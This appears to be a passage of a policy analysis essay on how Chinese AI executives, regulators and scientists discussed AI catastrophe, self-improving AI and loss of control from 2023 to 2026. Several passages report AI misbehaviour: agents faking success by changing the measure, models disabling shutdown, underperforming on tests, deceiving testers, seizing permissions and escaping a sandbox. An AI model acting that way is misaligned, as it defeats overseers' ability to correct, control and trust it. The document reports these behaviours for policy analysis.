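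DeepSeek's return to Wuzhen in November 2026 is a fairer comparison. It again sent an employee, research engineer Gao Xi. In Zhejiang Online's *全球开源领军者的“中国之约”* (2026), Gao says DeepSeek's real rival is time, not other companies. He argues that if AGI could lead to a cure for a cancer, every year of delay would mean more deaths. He adds that the team is looking for ways to make open models safer, including limits on what they can do, and will share its results. The article does not mention jobs.

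Gao argued for speed and sounded very different from Chen. DeepSeek may have become more careful as its listing approached. But Gao was answering questions about open-source AI, and the reporter may have left out a gloomier passage, as Guangming Net did the year before. The two speeches are also compatible, because under Chen's timetable companies should still have been evangelists for AI in 2026.

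## Tang Jie of Zhipu and Eric Xu of Huawei in 2026

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, stressed both the danger of AI and the need for speed in a single letter, whereas DeepSeek's speakers at Wuzhen had stressed the danger one year and speed the next. He is also a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, so people expect him to advise on risk, but unlike Zhang Yaqin he still has a company to protect. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhipu was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion (US$128 billion) in June 2026.

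Tang sent the letter, "The Great Wave Has Arrived", to staff on 11 July 2026. The technology news site 36Kr (36氪) published it in full the next day in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026). He had also addressed it to "partners" who care about the future of AI, so he probably expected outsiders to read it.

### What Tang told his staff

Tang announced a two-year plan called "Touch High", under which Zhipu would aim for AGI instead of quick profits. He named four priorities:

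- long tasks, in which a model plans and works for weeks, months or even years
- autonomous agent systems, in which thousands of specialised agents debate, share out work and check each other's code
- full self-training, in which AI produces its own training data and rewrites its own code inside a secure sandbox
- "extreme safety governance", which he said he most wanted to emphasise

Tang expected AI that trains itself to develop a sense of self, then to touch on human emotions and finally consciousness. He considered the path to superintelligence open and irreversible. Zhou Hongyi had made similar forecasts about consciousness in 2023, but Tang gave no dates or version numbers. Tang clearly takes superintelligence seriously, though jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies generally take it less seriously than AGI.

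He borrowed one argument from a Google DeepMind report. Even if no single AI ever surpassed a human, very many human-level AIs could together amount to a superintelligence, because they would think faster than people and copy each other's experience freely. If about a thousand were running at the start and the number grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100 million in five years, provided computing power could keep up.

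Tang wrote that a technology powerful enough to change the course of civilisation can survive only if it is safe. He said this was not needless worry, but he did not describe a catastrophe. He wanted research on superalignment (keeping a superintelligence acting as people intend) to advance in step with superintelligence itself.

As technical remedies, he proposed that Zhipu build ethics, social norms and Chinese law into its models as basic principles, instead of adding safety patches afterwards, and that it invest heavily in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a model produce a given decision. Building values in from the start might avoid the weakness that Zhou later saw in moral training added at the end. But developers still teach values mostly through examples and rewards, and nobody knows how to make a model treat a value as an unbreakable rule. Interpretability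 might at least show whether the training had worked.

Tang also argued that safety comes from openness, because many people can inspect and improve an open model. Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed, but, as Amodei has argued since 2023, the company can't withdraw an open model after release or repair every copy. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, points out that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang's defence of openness was therefore closer to a current policy dispute than his remarks about superintelligence were. He did not mention the possible limits, and his complaint about a few people's rules taking advanced AI away from everyone else reads more like criticism of the Americans than of Beijing.

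### Money for safety

Tang promised resources on the scale of ten billion for interpretability, without naming a currency or a deadline. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on all its research and development in the first half of 2026 and lost 2.07 billion, according to 深网's *智谱的钱花哪儿了？* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about 8.5 billion yuan on research and development over the two years of the plan, which is less than ten billion even if Tang meant yuan.

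Zhipu had just raised a large sum, though. On 9 July, two days before the letter, it placed 19.78 million new shares with investors at HK$1,588 each, for net proceeds of HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion). It planned to spend the money by the end of 2027 on core research and computing infrastructure, on commercial expansion and acquisitions, and on working capital and its capital structure, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). By 31 August it had used about 35% of the proceeds, 陈 (2026) reports in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI*.

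In September Zhipu raised about US$5 billion more through new shares and convertible bonds. It assigned around 60% of this to its next model, full self-training and the computing power they need. The rest was split into 15% for expansion and acquisitions and 25% for working capital and capital structure, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. The plan names self-training but not safety, though some interpretability work could come under model research. The ten billion might include computers that Zhipu also uses for other purposes.

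Zhipu promised in the 2024 joint commitments to maintain a safety team, but there is no known figure for its size. The interpretability pledge is larger than anything other Chinese executives are known to have promised for safety, but there is no public evidence so far that Zhipu is spending that much. The company could settle much of the doubt by publishing a yearly spending figure.

### The smallest loop

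Zhipu's September filing describes full self-training as a loop in which the current model would build the environments used to train the next one. The current model would generate training data by competing against copies of itself, and other models would judge the data's quality, with occasional human spot checks. Agents would turn real work into new training tasks, attempt them and write programs to check the answers. The model would also improve the software that runs it.

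On 17 September Tang announced a result for the last of these. An agent driven by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had built and tuned the system that serves a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to customers. The system runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. In under two weeks the agent had tripled the amount of work the system could do. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" now existed, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

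Tang explained that agents often got stuck because they couldn't identify why a change had made things worse, and seldom because they couldn't write code. A test that takes hours and shows only that output fell by 20% gives an agent little indication of what to try next. His team therefore gave the agent quick, narrow checks that showed whether a calculation was right, which steps took the most time and which option worked best under which conditions. Using these checks, the agent found, for example, that two steps that should have run at the same time were running one after the other. Its fix cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% of the total to under 1%.

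The result is a modest form of self-improvement. Running three times as efficiently does not make a model more intelligent, although it frees computing power for experiments. But Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) reports that Tang also said each task an agent completes can become training material for its successor, which would improve the model's abilities.

Tang wrote that people still set the goals, design the feedback and review every high-risk change. This formally satisfies the red line Zhipu's chief executive signed in 2024, which bars AI from improving itself without human approval and help. How well it works depends on whether the reviewers understand what they approve. *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026) quotes Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University who has found that self-improving agents sometimes report success after changing the measure of success. He adds that their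 code and reports can become too long for people to check, so reviewers end up asking the AI about its own work. Zhipu's narrow checks should make it harder for an agent to report false success, provided it can't alter the checks.

Tang gave a more direct warning in the autumn. On 2 November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI, one that could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. No full text of his statement has been found, so it is unclear which risks he meant or whether he proposed new remedies. A loss of human oversight is close to a loss of control, so this is the closest he is known to have come to warning of catastrophe himself.

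### Why he pursues what he warns about

Tang gave his reasons for building self-improving AI in the July letter. He thought that good human-made training data would soon run out and that engineers' working speed limited progress. He also suspected that foreign companies were planning clusters of one or two million chips so that their models could train themselves. He believed a company that improved its models faster would pull far ahead, and that nobody could reverse the trend. If he was right about all this, a company that chose not to build self-improving AI would only fall behind.

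Someone who believes self-improving AI would be powerful can both want it and fear it. American developers reason similarly, and 字母榜 calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic in a headline. But Anthropic has also asked for the option of pausing AI development worldwide. Tang is not known to have asked for anything similar, and he ended his letter by writing that failing to reach the summit would be defeat.

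Tang's demand that superintelligence and superalignment advance in step could have supported a pause, since taken literally it means Zhipu should hold back self-training whenever safety research falls behind. But the letter gives no test for deciding when that has happened and does not promise to wait. The secure sandbox is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI disclosed that same month that a model had escaped from one.

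Commercial motives probably mattered too. 字母榜 saw the letter as a way to explain to staff and outsiders how Zhipu would use its new money. Telling investors that a technology might change civilisation makes it sound valuable, and a section on safety makes the company sound responsible. But general reassurance would have cost less than promising ten billion for one branch of research.

Tang was politically careful. He wrote that AI must serve both human wellbeing and national strategy, and that reaching greater heights would help defend national security. He may have written this to avoid official disapproval or because he believes it.

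### How people received Tang's statements

Most coverage of the letter was about Zhipu's ambitions. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), a short news item, listed the four priorities and noted the emphasis on interpretability. Jiang focused on the decision to pursue AGI over quick profits. On 13 July, the first trading day after the letter, Zhipu's shares closed almost unchanged, while those of its rival MiniMax fell 17%. Investors evidently didn't take Tang's remarks about safety as bad news.

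字母榜 gave the dangers more attention, warning that humans might lose control of AI if it took over its own training. An autonomous system could keep acting on an error and magnify it, rather than give one wrong answer as a model may today.

Chinese reports on the September result treated it as good news. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) called it the first publicly announced case of a Chinese developer using self-improvement in a working service, and said it would help Chinese models catch up. It does not mention risk. No official criticism of Tang's warnings is publicly known.

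### Other executives on self-improvement

Other Chinese technology leaders who discussed self-improvement in 2026 mostly sounded enthusiastic or matter-of-fact. In March Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She saw a practical way to achieve it. Her audience was full of senior policymakers and investors, according to Chow (2026) in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, and she evidently saw no need to play the subject down in front of them.

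Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. The phrase makes it sound like ordinary engineering, but he could still think it dangerous. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, also wrote to his staff in July, promising to take no salary until the company achieved AGI and to give some of his own shares to employees and open-source developers. 字母榜's account of the letter mentions no commitment on safety.

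### Xu's answer to the Americans

Eric Xu of Huawei spoke on the same day that Tang announced his smallest loop, and five days after Amodei called for a slowdown. At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, a journalist asked Xu what the company thought of the American appeals. He began by saying that the leading American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know where they are", and that they might therefore see a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot.

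Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) quotes Xu's conclusion that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks from AI development". He added that people need to "strike a balance" between advancing AI and controlling its dangers.

Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), which draws on this version, Xu also said that most Chinese models are open-source, which makes their progress relatively transparent, and that people must at least ensure that AI does good and not evil. He thought that once Chinese developers caught up, they might feel the same way as the Americans. He therefore did not dismiss the American fears, and he left open the possibility that Chinese companies would one day want to slow down too.

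Huawei has a commercial interest in faster AI development. Reuters describes it as China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough equipment to meet existing demand, so it would gain little from extra orders in the short term. But it was expanding production and would need customers for the additional chips.

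### Testing the argument

Xu's view that American laboratories may encounter dangers first is plausible. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said much the same to the Wall Street Journal. Some abilities appear only in stronger models, so a developer with weaker ones can't study them directly. Xu also had reason to complain that outsiders can't judge how advanced the American models are.

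But Chinese developers were already encountering some of these risks, as the behaviour of DeepSeek's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shown. Thorbecke also cites Qian's argument that many in the West underestimate China's progress in AI self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Tang's announcement supports that argument. Chinese companies may not yet see the worst dangers, but they could study milder versions without speeding up.

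Even if Xu were right that Chinese developers cannot feel the risks, that wouldn't be a reason to hurry towards them. If risk rises with capability, faster development brings the danger sooner and leaves less time for safety research that doesn't need a dangerous model. A company that reaches a risky level of capability in two years instead of one has an extra year to improve its sandboxes, monitoring and emergency plans.

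The best defence of Xu is that people need experience of a risk to manage it. Ma's work partly supports this. His team at Fudan is trying to design safe forms of self-improvement and has found that occasional escapes by agents help it understand the problem. He says ordinary testing covers the common cases but may miss the one in ten thousand that does serious damage. Although he considers talk of an AI doomsday exaggerated, he wants developers to build safety in from the start of training rather than wait for accidents to show them what they need.

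Chinese developers could also learn from accidents elsewhere. In the week of Xu's remarks, OpenAI said it would regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models, and Thorbecke wants Chinese and American companies and researchers to exchange such information directly. Second-hand reports would be less useful than access to the models, and American companies may leave out details that could help competitors. But Xu's complaint that only the Americans know what they have supports disclosure more than it supports acceleration.

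The strongest Chinese objection had appeared in July, two months before he spoke. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary in the business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报), argued that the usual way of handling risk, like raising a dam as the water rises, works only if the danger grows slowly enough for people to see it and respond. Self-improving AI might advance too fast for that, and automation would leave fewer people in a position to notice. A company that waited to feel the risk might have very little time to act.

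The commentary proposed five levels of control. Systems that automatically pursue a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Those that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure would need outside testing and limits on their resources. Zhipu's agent probably belongs somewhere between these two levels. The top level would in principle forbid unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI. So a mainland newspaper could publish a call to ban part of what the industry was pursuing, although the commentary did not come from an executive.

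### Reception at home and abroad

Xu had hedged nearly every sentence with "maybe" or "may", but several reports made him sound more certain. Stan notes that in the New York Post's version, Chinese researchers "must" increase their speed. In China, 快科技's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) presented his suggestion as a statement that catching up was the top priority for Chinese developers. It called this pragmatic and cited commentators who thought it realistic for China to close the technical gap before turning to risk management. That goes further than Xu, who wanted to balance the two. Foreign commentators were more critical. Thorbecke called acceleration the wrong answer for both countries and took Xu's remark as a sign of how unhelpful the debate had become.

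IT之家 reported Xu's answer alongside a remark by Jensen Huang of Nvidia that nobody in China talks about an AI doomsday. Huang was wrong, since Zhou and Zhang Yaqin had both spoken of threats to humanity, but his impression of the general mood was close to Xu's account of a market where people feel the risks less.

Xu's answer fitted government policy, since Beijing had just rejected American calls for a slowdown while issuing its own warnings (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He was gentler towards the Americans than the state press was. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused them of using safety to protect their market dominance, whereas Xu allowed that they might be seeing something real.

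His most politically daring remark that day was about trade. According to 信報's *華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險* (2026), he said all entrepreneurs wanted China and the United States to live in peace and both governments to stop interfering in the market.

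## What the Chinese state said about AI catastrophe over the same years

An executive who repeats an official warning takes little risk, so it matters what officials had said by the day each executive spoke. When Zhou Hongyi spoke in February 2023, Chinese officials had published almost no warnings about loss of control. When Eric Xu answered the journalist in September 2026, regulators had been publishing such warnings for two years, most recently three days earlier.

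### Before and just after Zhou's first warning

For years before ChatGPT, Chinese leaders had called for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and the state's control over the technology, not the risk that a system might escape its makers. An expert committee under the science ministry came closer to addressing that risk in September 2021, when it issued ethical norms with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The committee did not describe what might happen if people lost control, and it spoke for one ministry. The binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that followed over the next year dealt with online content.

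No known official Chinese text from before 23 February 2023 calls AI a threat to the human race or predicts that it will become self-aware, so Zhou seems to have spoken first. But ministries and their advisers publish so much that an obscure document could easily have been missed. People near the leadership also already knew of the idea. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once led a study session for the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making group, co-wrote a paper on catastrophe from self-improving AI.

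On 28 April 2023, two months after Zhou's warning, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for an environment that favours innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so the leaders may not have been thinking about machines as capable as people. They also named no risks. Zhou could have cited the statement to support almost anything he had said that spring, including his appeal for faster development.

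That July, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke more plainly about losing control. He told the Security Council that he wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He was partly talking about weapons that kill without human orders, and he did not mention extinction. MIRI, an American non-profit that wants governments to restrict superintelligence, includes the speech in its collection of quotations, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

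### From Bletchley to the Party plenum

In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international rules. A ministry's experts had advised in 2021 that AI always remain under human control, and the initiative repeated this demand with the backing of China's top leader.

A few weeks later, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British government summit. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentioned problems in keeping such models aligned with human intentions. This appears to be the first time the Chinese government signed a statement about AI catastrophe. Sheehan cautions that the declaration imposed no new duties and that China had another reason to sign, since its officials feared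 exclusion from global rule-making.

The first such warning in China's domestic rules was probably in the security requirements for generative AI services that TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, issued in February 2024. Most of the document deals with training data and forbidden content, but in the general provisions TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also named malicious software and biological and chemical weapons as dangers. TC260 set no test for any of these abilities, so a company could comply by saying it was paying attention. But regulators use the requirements to decide whether a chatbot may open to the public, so Chinese developers had reason to read them. A month later Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing red lines, two of which concern deception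 and self-copying.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, at a plenum that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, is ambiguous, so Sheehan interprets the phrase from its position in the text. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is in a different section. He concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public. An official explainer then made the meaning less clear by listing jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, whereas an article in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

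### Three editions of a safety framework

TC260's most detailed description of loss of control is in its AI safety framework, a non-binding guide for companies and regulators that it revises each September. The first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), describes the danger that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". The English translation says "there is a risk" of this, but the Chinese says only that nobody can rule it out, according to Reuters.

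The passage was one sentence and came last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption to the social order. The remedies for these risks begin with filtering training data and checking outputs, which may reduce discrimination but would do little to stop a system seeking power. Still, the risk it described, that AI could become self-aware and struggle with humans for control, was close to what Zhou had predicted nineteen months earlier.

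The 2025 edition described a more specific scenario, in which AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, far larger than anyone expected, and only then start to gather resources and power. TC260 also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website said was meant to guard against risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the new safeguards, which include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and a rule that humans keep the final decision.

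Alibaba and Huawei both helped with that edition, though Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. A company's public silence therefore doesn't show that its staff avoid the subject when regulators ask for advice. TC260 also became blunter about employment. In 2024 it wrote vaguely about changing views on work, but by September 2025 it expected "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". Chen Deli of DeepSeek made a similar prediction at Wuzhen two months later.

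In the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 began to describe some of the danger as present rather than future. The preface states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. TC260 now lists disobedience among models' technical faults, alongside invented answers and weak safeguards. A model may seize permissions it was never given, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

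TC260 supports this with incidents that developers and researchers have reported. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown program and kept working after users told them to stop. Some deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. One case, in which a model broke out of its test environment, matches OpenAI's accident in July 2026. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer network, and that a severe case could cause widespread damage without warning. Zhou had described the same mechanism that summer as "goal-driven loss of control."

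The 2026 edition also uses the word "catastrophic", where it calls for research into shared principles for handling such risks. But the same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority". The drafters want regulators to let companies try new products in controlled settings, with room for mistakes. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms that companies again took part in the drafting, under the CAC's guidance.

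The CAC and other agencies have started to turn parts of the voluntary framework into more specific guidance. In May 2026 they issued joint guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision with the user.

### What China's leaders said

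Senior leaders have said less and used less alarming language. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. In April Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

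Xi repeated this list at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in his clearest statement so far. According to MIRI, he said that because AI was advancing at a staggering speed, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted AI to always remain under human control. He did not say how likely he thought loss of control was, or mention human extinction. But he had gone from stating a principle in 2023 to naming the failure it was meant to prevent. Anyone in a Chinese company who warned of loss of control afterward could quote him.

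Xi also wants AI to advance quickly. In a translated Qiushi article from May 2026, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy, cited Xi's instruction that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the State Council's August 2025 plan, which set the 90% target, covers six areas, from scientific research to government. Officials have long said that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Zhou used nearly the same argument against the pause letter in March 2023, so his reply was much closer to the official line than his forecasts about conscious machines were.

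Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that policy has swung between control and growth depending on how far behind its rivals China thinks it is and how its economy is doing. The warnings only partly fit this pattern. They grew stronger while Chinese models were catching up, as one would expect, but the push for growth did not weaken.

### What officials called fearmongering

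On 8 September 2026, the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, Global Times reported the warning to Chinese readers under a headline about doomsday. The website of the Party-run Guangming Daily republished the Global Times article, which Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates. The state press was evidently free to report a warning of human extinction, at least when it came from Americans.

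Amodei proposed his slowdown on the 12th, and the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark followed. Lee writes that the ministry was dismissing Amodei's proposal, but Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, describes the remark as a response to a week of fears in Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity. If she is right, a Chinese executive who voiced the same fears would have been contradicting the foreign ministry.

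Lee's version fits the other official statements better. On 14 September, the same week, TC260 released the framework, which warned that AI might develop beyond human control. The government would hardly publish that while maintaining that there was no such danger. Global Times likewise aimed its "Cold War" accusation at the call to slow down, after reporting the researchers' fears without such hostility. Beijing rejected a slowdown proposed by an American competitor, along with the alarm that Americans were using to justify it. The word "fearmongering" implies that the Americans were exaggerating, and some officials may think the danger is remote, but neither amounts to denying that it exists.

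The website of the Party journal Qiushi had already published a commentary on the OpenAI accident in July that combined the same views. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, as putting the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20%. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number of people who consider the risk real, but insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. The commentary blames American policy for neglecting safety and cites the accident as proof. It also asks leading AI companies everywhere to proceed prudently and add guardrails to their models.

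In an article of 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His main worry was that people would use deepfakes and influence operations to destabilise society, and his second was cyberattacks that steal sensitive data. Thorbecke points out that he did not mention extinction. This shows that the most feared part of the Chinese state was not emphasising that risk. Chen may still think AI could escape control, since a security minister's job is to deal with hostile people.

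The Chinese state isn't entirely opposed to slowing down either. In the interview that People's Daily (2026) first published in January, Zeng Yi said it was better to slow the pace a little and secure the foundations than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. The interviewer complained that some developed countries had the accelerator to the floor. In that context, China could recommend a slower pace to others, whereas Amodei's proposal would have applied to China as well.

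### Qiushi and the intelligence explosion

The strongest official language appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, a Qiushi essay on the global governance of AI. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival.

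The alarming passage is a single sentence in a list of risks that cross borders, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about slow negotiations, competing international forums and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive alliances, and suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Those projects might build trust but would do little about an AI with its own goals.

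jacquesthibs reports a disagreement over what the essay means. Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. Even the phrase "intelligence explosion" is open to dispute. Qing wrote *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a burst of intelligence, whereas the usual technical term is *zhineng baozha*. The stronger meaning seems more likely here, because the essay also describes advanced agents as continually evolving by themselves.

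Diplomacy might explain the timing. Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. A warning about a danger common to all countries would have suited such talks, though the complaints about export controls would not have pleased the Americans.

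The warning about human survival was deliberate, and Qiushi's website kept it when it published an excerpt from the essay on 27 November. But much of the essay's content had already appeared in official or semi-official texts. The expert commentary of 2025 had mentioned threats to human survival, and TC260 had described disobedient and self-improving AI two months before. Qing added the claim that AI might form goals of its own, and publication in the Party's leading journal gave the warning more authority. The proposed remedies came largely from Xi's July speech, and none of them would restrict Chinese developers more than existing policy did. The essay suggests that the Party has become willing to speak more openly about these risks, but there is no sign yet that it will act differently.

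### The dates compared

The table pairs each warning with the most recent official statement before it. It includes warnings from former executives and the joint texts they signed, as well as Xu's remark, which was more an argument for speed than a warning.

| Statement | Date | Had the state said as much? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou: ChatGPT may become self-aware and threaten humanity | February 2023 | No. It had only called for AI to stay under human control |
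| Zhou: a successor to GPT-4 will be a conscious life form | March 2023 | No |
| Zhang Yaqin: compares AI to uranium | 2023, month unknown | Unclear. China first signed a text on catastrophic harm that November |
| Zhang Yaqin, Oxford: AI may threaten humanity's existence | October 2023 | Partly. Xi had backed human control, without mentioning extinction |
| Zhang Peng and others, Beijing: five red lines | March 2024 | Partly. TC260 had urged caution about deception and self-copying, but proposed no ban |
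| Zhang Yaqin: existential risks like those of nuclear weapons | 2024 | Partly. The Bletchley text covered catastrophe, not extinction |
| Tang Jie, Venice: emergency plans and safety assurance | September 2024 | Partly. The plenum had called for safety oversight |
| Zhang Peng: prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | October 2025 | Yes on the danger, no on the prohibition |
| Chen Deli: AI may replace most work and upset society | November 2025 | Mostly. TC260 had forecast falling demand for labour |
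| Tang: superintelligence needs "extreme safety governance" | July 2026 | Mostly. TC260 had described a leap in intelligence and loss of control |
| Zhou: agents can escape control while pursuing a goal | July 2026 | Mostly. Xi and the agent guidelines had named loss of control |
| Xu: Chinese AI may be too weak to meet the risks | September 2026 | Yes, and TC260 had just gone further |
| Zhou: loss of control is certain | October 2026 | Partly. Officials called it possible |
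| Tang: self-improving AI creates risks for human oversight | Reported November 2026 | Yes, in the September framework |

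## Scientists who went further and critics who were punished

Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Andrew Yao, three of China's best-known AI scientists, have spoken about AI catastrophe more openly than most executives, and all three hold influential posts. Zeng and Huang signed the pause letter, which Zhou Hongyi opposed. Other prominent people in China have been punished for speaking out about financial regulation and surveillance, but not for warning that AI threatens humanity.

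### Zeng Yi's case for a pause

Zeng directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In May 2023 he told Wen Hui Bao, a state-owned newspaper in Shanghai, why he had signed the letter. He said companies were all building large models but few explained how they would prevent the risks, and that a potential danger could become a real one within weeks. A six-month halt, he said, would give people time to solve some of the problems and think about the rest. He doubted it would be long enough, but thought it much better than no preparation. He also said that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

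Zeng called existing AI an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent. Unlike Zhou that February, he did not rely on a forecast of conscious machines. He worried that people would let AI make decisions for which it can't bear responsibility, and that convincing fakes would destroy trust. Someone could share these worries and still want rules on how people use AI rather than a halt in building it.

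The newspaper's editors raised larger fears too, asking in a note beside the interview whether humans might turn out to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. They also printed calmer opinions, including one from Liang Zheng, a governance researcher at Tsinghua, who thought governments were responding quickly enough. He pointed to the draft rules on generative AI that the CAC had published for comment a month earlier. Zeng was therefore defending the pause while regulators were asking for opinions about AI.

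Two months later Zeng went much further, telling the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's collection of quotations. China's ambassador had not gone that far at the same meeting, but Global Times published Zeng's remarks the next day. In March 2024 he said that superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

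Official bodies continued to promote him. He has co-chaired the World Internet Conference's AI committee with Zhou and others since 2024, and he helps lead the China AI Safety & Development Association. In 2026, People's Daily interviewed him about slowing down.

### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun was running the Beijing Academy of AI when he signed the pause letter. He had more at stake than Zeng, because his state-backed laboratory had built Wudao, one of China's first large language models. In a 2015 article that Logogram describes, he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" more intelligent than people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that it might be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AGI, which listed models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a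 machine consciousness that people cannot control.

By mid-2025 Huang's advice had changed. Asked whether progress in AI's abilities conflicted with safety, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has also said that society should invest as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that it would. Logogram points out that his own academy has produced little safety research.

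This is close to the government's policy and to Zhou's policy of developing AI quickly and adding protection. Huang may have moved towards the official line because it was safer. But he had always been hopeful about superintelligence, and he did not disown the letter. In the same interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram finds implausible because OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime. Huang is now the academy's chairman, so the people who oversee it evidently still trust him despite his signature.

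### Andrew Yao and the safety association

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". He called for attention to existential risks, and has asked for more than that in joint statements he has signed. MIRI lists him with Zeng among the leaders of the safety association.

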